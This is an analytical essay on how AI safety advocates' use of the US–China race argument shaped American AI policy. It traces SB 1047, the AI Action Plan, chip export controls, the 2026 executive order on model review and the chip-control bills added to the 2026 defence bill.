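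According to Responsible Statecraft, Andreessen claims that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their position when he brings up China and start talking about helping American companies win. Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, told the same outlet that experienced lobbyists talked about China "because it works". Neither remark shows that the argument decided the veto, and Andreessen had reason to exaggerate his influence. The bill's opponents also relied heavily on economic arguments about innovation.

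AI safety advocates seem to have contributed little to this campaign. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published while the bill was before the legislature, may have made talk of a race more respectable among people who took advanced AI seriously, but Andreessen Horowitz would have run its website without him. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything could get it done. That gave supporters and opponents of regulation the same reason to use the word.

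### The AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks said that R1 showed how competitive the AI race was, and that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies". Dario Amodei also believed the United States was in a race, but he used the release to argue for slowing China through tighter export controls.

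When the administration asked for advice on a national AI plan, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than thirty times, by Transformer's count, and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition.

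The AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, began by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It called for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging states from regulating AI, and buying more AI for the government, especially the Defense Department. But it also recommended exploring location verification for exported chips, an idea the safety community supported and IAPS had worked out in detail.

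The fullest study of how this came about is by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Hashim, Coleman Snell and a fourth author, who summarised it for Transformer. They describe two versions of the AI race story. Officials in Biden's White House came to believe that human-level AI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would dominate permanently. The study traces this belief to a group that included Eric Schmidt, Amodei, CSET, RAND, and Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET and RAND. Several of Trump's officials rejected that forecast. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent human-level AI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". These officials thought winning meant getting the world to use American chips and software. They also had ties to a different set of companies and investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, Scale AI and Peter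 Thiel.

The plan's reasons therefore did not come from AI safety advocates, but advocates had helped persuade the government to treat AI as a race with China. By 2025 both parties accepted that view, so an adviser who wanted to remove regulations did not have to argue for it. Nobody can measure how much of that agreement came from safety advocates, since the Pentagon and its suppliers had been saying much the same since 2019. The article's account of the advocates deserves some weight because it criticises organisations that share its publisher's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving).

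The argument did not always succeed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters of the ban warned that without it the United States would lose the arms race to China. As Abiri notes, the ban did not become law.

### Is China in the race?

The charge of hawkishness is more serious if the advocates helped spread a false story. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length a similar argument that the only real race to human-level AI is between companies based mainly in the United States, and that many who promote a race with China profit from it.

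Transformer reports that China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI applications through the economy and does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer also reports that the government has not tried to gather the country's compute in one place, as a serious state project would require, and that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

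Official plans include only what a government chooses to publish, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said that they want to build human-level AI. A supporter of the chip controls could also reply that the controls may be part of the reason China looks uninterested in the race. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that Chinese laboratories would be unwise to bet everything on scale when they had fewer advanced chips and less money.

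If the critics are right, the United States already has much of the time for caution that advocates hoped to gain by keeping China behind. It could regulate its own developers with little fear of falling behind, and chip controls would do less for safety than their supporters believe. The critics' finding therefore supports the case for domestic rules more than the case for export controls.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. There are some signs that this idea makes caution harder to defend in both China and the United States. When the Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai told Samm Sacks that its first line made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. In the spring of 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese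 scientists to call for international cooperation on AI. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, accused American lawmakers of "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

These are anecdotes, and the attacks on Sanders came from an industry group and a member of Trump's cabinet. AI safety advocates share the blame only to the extent that they made suspicion of China seem like a normal part of caring about safety.

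### Lower standards for military AI

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute accuse safety organisations more directly. They use "safety" in the engineer's sense of preventing a system from harming its surroundings. Engineers judge a system against a risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody has to act.

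Their main example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose people to no more risk than they accepted in everyday life, or about one death a year for every 10,000 people. He wanted experts to estimate the risk and society to decide whether it was acceptable. He thought autocracies and armies set such limits to protect themselves, while democracies also count the harm to each person.

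Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken over this decision. They say these groups cite a race with China and speculative existential risks to justify putting AI quickly into weapons and critical infrastructure. The groups also use engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" more loosely than engineers do, so a system can appear to have met a standard when none has been set. Khlaaf and Myers West think this could weaken the United States against China, because the US military would depend on unreliable systems that an enemy could exploit.

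Starr proposed his limits during an arms race, so his case is a good answer to anyone who thinks such a race rules out high standards. The accusation against safety organisations is too broad. SB 1047 would have required testing by law, taking part of the decision away from the companies. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors made a similar complaint when they compared the risks that racing officials might accept with Arthur Compton's limit for the first atomic test.

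The accusation fits Amodei's "entente" better, since he wanted democracies to use AI to gain military superiority. But even Anthropic restricted the Pentagon's military use of its models, according to Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI*.

### Would deregulation make the country safer?

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, takes national security as the goal and asks whether removing safety rules would serve it. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would, and thinks this belief depends on three assumptions.

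1. A country that moves faster will gain a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI spreads too quickly, and reports that the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months.
2. Safety rules slow innovation a great deal. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment.
3. The speed gained is worth more to national security than the protection lost. He replies that deregulation would expose the country to cyberattacks and mass disinformation first, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AI systems that nobody could control.

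Abiri's reply to the second assumption is his weakest. Much of the research he cites is about environmental rules, which generally had small effects on competitiveness, and AI rules could have different effects. His reply to the first is stronger, but it is a problem for safety advocates as well as their opponents. If a lead lasts only months, a country cannot use it for years of careful research, and the argument for using chip controls to gain time is much weaker. Anthropic answers that the lead is small because of smuggling and copying, which the government could stop.

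As the third reply shows, people who oppose a testing requirement because it helps China count the harm from a delay but not the harm an untested model could do. An untested model that helps terrorists make a pathogen would also harm national security, no matter who built it.

### When compute stands in for harm

In *The LLM Mirage* (2026), Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, object to the use of compute as a measure, on which both rationales for chip controls rely. They think officials turned to compute because they could count it. Biden's 2023 order listed biological weapons and cyberattacks among its concerns, but like the export rules, it used a computing threshold to decide what it covered. None of the rules specified which uses of AI they were meant to prevent. Gupta and Reddie argue that compute started as a rough sign of danger and became the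 thing officials were trying to control.

Their technical evidence is that some military AI needs very little compute. Ukrainian forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, and run them on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer roughly fourteen times less powerful than an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is used to train a model that identifies radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Chip controls set at the level of an A100 would not prevent either use.

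Gupta and Reddie also describe how easily the policy changed. The Commerce Department announced the end of the Diffusion Framework without discussing the weapons the framework was supposed to prevent, and later in 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200. They argue that because nobody had defined the harm, officials did not have to produce evidence before reversing the policy, and the dispute became a negotiation over business.

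The second point is convincing, and it applies to safety advocates who argued for chip controls without naming the danger they feared most. The technical evidence weakens the military rationale much more than the safety rationale. Someone worried about an AI system escaping human control has far more reason to watch the largest training runs than to fear a targeting model running on a Jetson. Gupta and Reddie also cite DeepSeek's R1 as a leading model trained on chips that complied with the controls. But some of DeepSeek's chips were H800s, which complied only because the 2022 rule let Nvidia sell a fast chip with slow links between chips. This flaw in one threshold doesn't show that every threshold would fail.

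They propose that governments define harmful uses of AI and test systems for the relevant abilities, with benchmarks that experts keep up to date. Safety advocates have asked for similar tests since at least 2023. The definition is too broad because it covers any system that can "create an asymmetric advantage in conflict", which would include almost any useful military AI.

### What safety rules would cost in a race

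Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to AI safety, answered the China argument in late 2025 in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He accepted that the United States was in a race with China and should win it, then estimated the cost of the main proposals at the time, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These proposals would require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results.

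1. Two nonprofits that already test models, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate. He allowed $25 million for a large company.
2. He expected OpenAI's next major model to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. Testing would therefore add at most $25 million ÷ $25 billion, or 0.1 per cent.
3. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would make the true cost about ten times higher, or 1 per cent.
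4. Later demands, such as outside audits and location verification for chips, might add another 1 per cent.
5. The United States had about ten times as much compute as China. After a 2 per cent increase in costs, it could still train a model 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8, times as large as China's best.

Alexander compared this with projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the compute that each country would add in 2026.

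| Policy on chips | New American compute relative to new Chinese compute |
|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 31 times |
| No sales, with smuggling at its usual rate | 10 times |
| Sales of the advanced chips then under discussion | About 1.7 times |

On these figures, selling chips to China would reduce the United States' lead far more than safety rules would. Alexander asked why some people who opposed safety rules by arguing that they would help China, including David Sacks, also supported selling it chips. His answer was that they disliked regulation and found the safety movement a convenient villain.

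The comparison is rough, because the figure of 9.8 starts from the compute each country already had, while the table counts only new compute. The 1 per cent estimate is based on conversations with a few people. Alexander acknowledged that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, but even then the advantage would fall only to about 9.1 (10 ÷ 1.1).

Some of Astral Codex Ten's readers thought Alexander's estimate far too low. One wrote that location verification would mean redesigning how companies sell chips and run data centres. Avellar and Grunewald's later estimate, at most a few tens of millions of dollars for the whole industry, suggests that this reader was too pessimistic. A harder objection to answer is that some advocates want to stop companies from using more compute in a training run than the last generation of models used, and the cost of that limit would grow as companies bought more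 chips. Another reader distinguished "light" rules, which one country can sensibly adopt alone, from "heavy" ones, which make little sense without an international agreement, and Alexander's calculation covers only the light ones.

He also thought safety rules might help the United States in the race. SB 53 makes companies disclose how they protect model weights, which should make Chinese theft harder, and location checks on chips would help catch smugglers.

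The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, likewise argued that compulsory tests before release would not make the United States lose its lead. It called zero-sum competition "a dangerous framework", then set that worry aside to keep its paper to a manageable scope. This is close to what critics mean when they say advocates sidelined their own concerns. The group accepted its opponents' measure of success to win the argument about the US lead. Alexander also took the race as given for the purposes of his essay, but he went further, writing that safety advocates "actually want to win the race with China" because anyone who expects superintelligence should fear a dictatorship getting it first.

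### The order that Trump postponed

In the spring of 2026, officials in Washington began to worry about Mythos, an American model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic, its developer, had not released it widely, and banks and other institutions feared what hackers could do with such a tool. The White House drafted an executive order under which developers would give the government advanced models to examine before release. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* reports that an early version required this, but officials then made it voluntary. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) cites a report that companies would have handed over their models between 14 and 90 days before release.

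Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, and the White House had invited technology executives to watch, but he called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* relayed a report that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had pressed him not to go ahead because the order could slow development. Sacks had earlier said he could accept the order.

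The China argument had now briefly stopped a voluntary programme that, by Alexander's reckoning, could have imposed very little burden. By 2 June Trump had signed a version that asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*).

### Export powers used against Anthropic

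About two weeks later the Commerce Department went much further. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday in June and had taken it offline by Friday. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, who helped write the 2022 chip controls, reconstructed the events. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had apparently called someone in the administration about a way around the model's safeguards. The department then sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export.

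According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could provide its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. It could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom presumably worked on the models.

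Anthropic had spent years asking the government to use export controls more forcefully. Its critics said it was getting what it had asked for, while its sympathisers suspected revenge for the limits it had placed on the Pentagon. Jacobin saw less conflict than either group did, because Anthropic and the White House both treated AI as a competition between great powers.

The critics' remark is only partly fair. Anthropic had asked for chip controls written as public rules and aimed mainly at China. It had also supported the Diffusion Framework, which restricted exports of model weights but exempted companies from allied countries. The administration stopped enforcing that framework, then used a private letter to impose a stricter control on one company, with the same restrictions for a Canadian bank as for a Chinese spy. McGuire pointed out that Canadians could not use the models, while loopholes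 allowed the chips used to make such models to reach China.

But as Ole Wæver's warning to activists implies, Anthropic had no reason to expect officials to use the power only as it wished. By arguing that advanced AI was a national-security matter for the Commerce Department, Anthropic had helped give the department grounds to decide that Anthropic's product was one.

The letter was also a poor safety measure. Any way around Fable's safeguards would work as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, yet the order left Americans free to use the model. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from its foreign customers in time. The department used export law because it was available, and export law restricts products according to who receives them and where. Saif Khan's 2021 proposal had the same limitation.

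Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to the best models is becoming part of allies' national cyber defence, and that Washington can withdraw it within days. They suggest that smaller countries protect themselves partly by using models with published weights. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in such models. A measure taken to protect American security may therefore have given allies a reason to rely on Chinese AI, which Sacks had hoped to prevent by exporting more.

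### The calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for caution without making it conditional on defeating China first. It proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Sam Altman agreed that the pace needed to slow. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also counts leaders at Google among the supporters.

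Trump refused. Garekar reports that Trump saw AI leadership as central to competition with China and wanted as little regulation as possible, while his allies dismissed the executives' fears as overblown or self-serving. Congress was divided and inactive. Garekar thought major safety legislation and global cooperation were both unlikely until something went badly wrong.

The advocates' earlier statements probably did some harm here. Amodei had been telling Washington since 2024 that democracies must stay ahead in AI, and four months before his September essay Anthropic had called for a longer lead to leave room for careful rules. A president could accept the need to stay ahead, ignore the part about rules, and conclude that nothing should endanger that lead. Trump had said almost the same thing in May. But the people who reportedly lobbied him then were Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks, and his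 dislike of regulation did not depend on Amodei's essays.

Amodei was also easier to accuse of serving his company's interests than an independent scientist was, because a slower pace might benefit a company near the front of the field.

The United States and China moved towards official talks on AI, which may have surprised both sides of this dispute. Transformer had reported in the spring that the two governments were considering talks, with Bessent leading for the American side. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The Chinese government called the dialogue an AI dialogue. Amodei's essay cannot be the main cause of the talks, since officials had been considering them for months.

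The dialogue is evidence against the strongest form of the hawkishness charge. The two governments agreed to talk about AI despite years of race rhetoric, and an administration that refused to slow its own companies was willing to discuss accidents with its rival. But the talks did not commit either country to limit anything, so they fall far short of the agreements safety advocates want.

### Did advocates need the China argument?

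Any case for a rule aimed at China had to include some argument about China. The officials who approved the 2022 controls had their own military reasons, and advocates who repeated those reasons may have added little except technical detail on how to write the rule.

From SB 1047 to the postponed order, talk about China mostly helped opponents of rules for American developers. The release of Mythos is what changed the Trump administration's position. McGuire, a guest on ChinaTalk, credited it with a "sea change" in Washington's view of AI policy, after two years in which officials had mocked the Biden administration for overreacting. Engadget suggested that voters' anger about job losses and electricity bills may also have contributed. Neither cause depended on a belief that China was about to overtake the United States.

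Officials still saw Mythos as a national-security problem. They worried about attacks on banks, hospitals and power companies, and supporters of the May order warned that hostile states could use such a model against Americans. Max Tegmark had recommended this kind of argument, in which the AI itself threatens the country, and it led the government to look at what American companies were building. So far it has led to little beyond a voluntary 30-day review and one poorly targeted letter.

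The argument would have been less effective in 2019 or 2022, when no model could do what Mythos did. Before such models existed, advocates of chip restrictions had to rely on forecasts, and officials were much more willing to act on a forecast about China than on one about losing control of AI. By 2026 the advocates could point to a working system, but the president had also learned to cite China in response.

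## 2026: Chip-control bills reach the annual defence bill

On 3 December 2026 Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to put three chip-control bills into the annual defence bill. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that the other House and Senate leaders had already consented. The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit which AI chips American companies can sell to China, the Chip Security Act would make them track the chips they export, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Negotiators had not yet released the final text and both chambers still had to pass it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

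Negotiators had dropped the GAIN AI Act from the previous year's defence bill at about the same stage.

### The licences Congress wanted to stop

In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to carry out Trump's decision to allow sales of the H200 to China. Officials would judge each export application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the rule capped shipments at half of each chip's American sales. That would still have let China buy nearly 900,000 chips, about twice what its own factories were expected to make that year. Exporters had to certify that their customers had checks to keep the Chinese military from using the chips. Chris McGuire, who had helped write the 2022 controls, thought no policy could allow such sales while being enforceable and protecting American security.

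Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licensing records in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. If all the chips were as powerful as an H200, the total would be more than seventeen times the 50,000 that Biden's Diffusion Framework would have allowed a country such as Switzerland over three years.

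None of the approved H200 chips had shipped to China by May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments there. This was partly because Beijing had told Chinese technology companies to pause their orders. Congress was therefore trying to cancel permissions under which no chips had yet reached a Chinese data centre.

### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would require

Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House on 18 December 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. In April 2026 Jim Banks, the Republican behind the GAIN AI Act, introduced a Senate version with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four other senators. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) measures chips by total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, as the export rules do, and divides them into two classes.

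| Class | Main tests | Example | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | TPP of 4,800 or more; or a lower TPP with enough density; or fast memory or links | H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 | Possible, after Congress has had 30 days to object |
| Restricted | TPP of 21,000 or more; or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 21 | Nvidia's best Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200 | Officials must refuse |
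| Restricted because it is new | First marketed after 1 January 2026, and above the covered class's limits on processing power | A future chip designed to slip under the rules | Officials must refuse |

The provision on new chips is meant to stop Nvidia from designing another chip like the A800 or H20 for the Chinese market. Officials would have to refuse to license a new chip even if it were only as powerful as Nvidia's A100 from 2020, but they could license the H200, which has more than three times the A100's processing power.

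Before licensing a covered chip, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the buyer does not and will not help the Chinese military or intelligence services. It would also have to certify that the sale would not leave American buyers short of chips, reduce the American lead in installed processing power, or harm national security. The department would not have to certify anything about accidents or whether the buyer tests its models.

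Congress could then block the licence by passing a joint resolution, which the president could veto. The procedure copies the one for arms sales. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales since the 1970s, and none has stopped a sale. Khawam points out that the real bargaining over arms happens earlier, because the State Department generally does not proceed while a senior committee member objects. That custom developed outside the statute, so it would not automatically apply to the Commerce Department.

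The bill would do more to limit the president's discretion over restricted chips. If the rule on Blackwell chips were in a statute, a president could not simply trade it away, as the administration did with its H20 ban in 2025. This would partly address Ole Wæver's warning that those in power can redefine security whenever they like, although Congress would still judge sales by their effect on American security.

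The Senate text would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until two weeks after the administration delivers an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", which must include a framework "to win the artificial intelligence race". Safety advocates who support the bill for its limits on chips are therefore backing a bill that would also require officials to plan for a race.

### Permanent, or at least eighteen months?

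Reports differ on how long the ban on the most advanced chips would last. In January Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, said it would stop sales of Blackwell chips for at least two years, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. A July news item, reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office as *Tech* (2026), said the Senate version had cut this to 18 months. On 1 December Lau and colleagues wrote that an updated version would ban the sales permanently. After Scott gave his approval, Eastland reported that the ban would last "at least 18 months".

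The earlier texts require officials to refuse every restricted chip, but they let the Commerce Department change the definition of a restricted chip 24 months after it delivers the Victory Strategy. The prohibition would therefore be permanent, though the list of prohibited chips could shrink. If negotiators kept this design and shortened the wait to 18 months, both recent accounts could be correct. But Lau and colleagues were describing one of several drafts in circulation, and only the final text can settle the question.

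The six-month difference could matter. If the administration delivered its strategy in January 2027, a 24-month wait would end in January 2029, the month Trump leaves office. An 18-month wait would end in July 2028, leaving his officials half a year to loosen the definition. Under the Senate text, they would first have to consult Congress, win a majority vote on an interagency committee and find that the change would not harm national security.

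### Tracking chips and withholding machines

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad or to monitor the inventory. IAPS had worked out how to track location by timing a chip's replies to a server. Something looser, such as software that reports which chips a customer has, might meet the inventory requirement.

Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November, shortly before its chief executive was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas data centres to use its own tracking tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 processors and would show government auditors which chips a customer had and where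 they were. The announcement made it hard to argue that tracking was infeasible, though Nvidia would be running the checks on chips it sold.

The MATCH Act returns to CSET's original 2019 proposal to withhold chipmaking machines. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) describes the version that lawmakers introduced in April, which covered deep ultraviolet lithography systems and advanced etching tools. It applied to whole companies as well as individual factories, because a Chinese company could otherwise buy a machine for an old factory and move it to an advanced one. The lawmakers aimed it at five companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

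Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn had wanted the American, Dutch and Japanese governments to act together. The April version of the bill gave allies 150 days to adopt similar restrictions, after which the United States would impose its own on their companies' goods. Negotiators later replaced a ban on repairing restricted machines already in China with a requirement that ASML and its competitors get American permission first.

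### From committee to the defence bill

Mast's committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act on 21 January by 42 votes to 2. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had shared a post calling the bill an attack on the president's authority, and added, "Correct." About a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar criticisms within two days, and two of them made the same typo. Nobody has shown who, if anyone, paid for the posts. Mast blamed Nvidia, which has not confirmed any connection.

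These critics mostly questioned whether the bill's supporters were loyal to Trump and said little about AI risk. The post that Sacks shared claimed that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were behind the bill. Arguing from national security had spared the bill the "doomer" label in this dispute, but it did not prevent a quarrel over its supporters' political loyalties.

By mid-July the committee had approved versions of all three bills, and they were due to go into a package of agreed changes to the Senate's defence bill. The Chinese embassy objected to "negative content about China" in the legislation (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed on 14 July by 50 to 46, with Democrats opposing the war with Iran and the size of the defence budget. The House passed its own version eight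 days later by 219 to 206 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The chip bills were still pending when the scandal over Nvidia began in the autumn.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without buying them. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew to serve Chinese customers over the internet. In mid-November the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule against this. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

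According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) in total to companies based in China or another embargoed country. That limit equals about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each, which can be used to estimate how much training it allows.

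- Chips: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s
- Ninety days' work at 40 per cent of peak speed: about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is roughly a quarter of what the cluster of 10,000 A100s in Virginia would do in the same time, and about 2 per cent of the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order.

The rule adds together the capacity of data centres that share work. It also applies if an operator begins using chips it already has to serve Chinese customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those that online shops use.

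The Bureau's legal authority is uncertain. It had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the operator sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had also supported a bill to let it regulate such rentals, apparently believing it needed one. The Bureau now maintains that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. Nvidia says it supports legislation to settle the matter, and the AI OVERWATCH Act now has its own provisions on remote access.

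The essay *Export Controls Are AI Safety* had suggested letting Chinese firms rent computing power under supervision instead of buying chips. The November rule leaves room for this, because officials can license a rental and attach conditions. According to Lau and colleagues, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban remote access to the most advanced chips, so Chinese firms could not rent those even under supervision.

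### What safety groups told Congress

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and company heads signed it. The statement described AI itself as a threat to humanity and did not name any country.

Its political arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, endorsed the Chip Security Act on different grounds. The Action Fund called smuggling to "our adversaries" one of the most urgent gaps in national security. It estimated that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024, and said these powered "everything from PLA missile simulations to Uyghur surveillance systems" (the PLA is the Chinese army). The endorsement does not mention extinction or loss of control.

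The fund could have used the same number to make a safety argument. If the smuggled chips were as fast as H100s and were all in one place, they could perform about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in ninety days, enough to train a very large model in a laboratory that no outsider could inspect. Missile simulations are a less natural example, since even Tarun Chhabra thought export controls would not really affect weapons modelling.

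It was natural for the fund to discuss smuggling when endorsing a bill about it, and nothing suggests that its concern was insincere. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had listed rival states and uncontrolled AI as threats in the same 2025 paper, so a congressional aide could easily have found both. But he had also proposed chips that stop working unless someone renews their licence. The fund now recommended location verification partly because it needed no "kill switches, backdoors, or hardware changes". That reassured companies and foreign buyers, but it also meant disowning a feature that would be valuable if an AI system ever had to be shut down.

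Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made a similar choice in a letter to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, which had accused China and others of copying American models on an industrial scale by training on their answers. The Russian-language outlet RTVI, summarising a Nextgov/FCW report, says ARI asked the government to stop exports of chips that could help China do this. Eric Gastfriend, ARI's executive director, argued that a government serious about protecting American models must be equally serious about restricting the computing power needed to copy them.

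Copying matters for safety too, because a developer can reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards. But the letter, as reported, was about adversaries taking what belongs to American companies. Chip controls also only partly address copying, because it lets a developer reach a given level of ability with less computing power than the original model needed.

This language is hard to distinguish from the language used by organisations with no particular interest in AI safety. FDD Action is allied with the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, and its endorsement of the bill, *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), argued that American chips must never power China's military and intelligence services and that American buyers should come first. American Compass, a conservative think tank, praised the bill as "how America First policy looks". The policy lead of the Center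 for AI Safety Action Fund had described the GAIN AI Act in almost the same words the year before.

### Why the bills survived

The GAIN AI Act also had a hawkish Republican sponsor and support from safety groups, and it had passed the Senate. China hawks and safety advocates were on the same side in both years, so their support alone cannot explain why negotiators dropped that bill and kept its successors.

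One difference was the H200 sales, which Trump announced just after negotiators had removed the GAIN AI Act. Mast introduced his bill within days. Supporters could now object to a specific decision to arm a competitor, rather than rely on a disputed shortage of chips in the United States. Mast told his committee that the bill was about "the future of military warfare". The near-unanimous vote in January and the Senate agreement in July both came before the scandal, so the hawks had already built a majority around the H200 decision.

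The scandal weakened the opposition at the point where the GAIN AI Act had failed. On 29 October, as Lau and colleagues recount, *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset who was close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The government was already investigating whether Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, had helped smuggle chips to China. Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair and resigned on 12 November. He returned eleven days later, after Trump had lobbied the board.

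The alleged intelligence link remains under investigation. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Huang testified in writing that Nvidia had obeyed the law and that he never believed Alice Huang was a spy. Meeks said that during nearly twelve hours of closed questioning on 1 December, Huang accepted that some chips had ended up in China.

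The investigation had a political effect regardless of its outcome. Owen Tedford, an analyst at Beacon Research, told the *Financial Times* that there was "absolutely increased momentum" for the legislation, according to Mint. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. Banks claimed that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill in 2025. A year later, Nvidia's chief executive answered questions about smuggling and told senators that the best chips should go to American companies.

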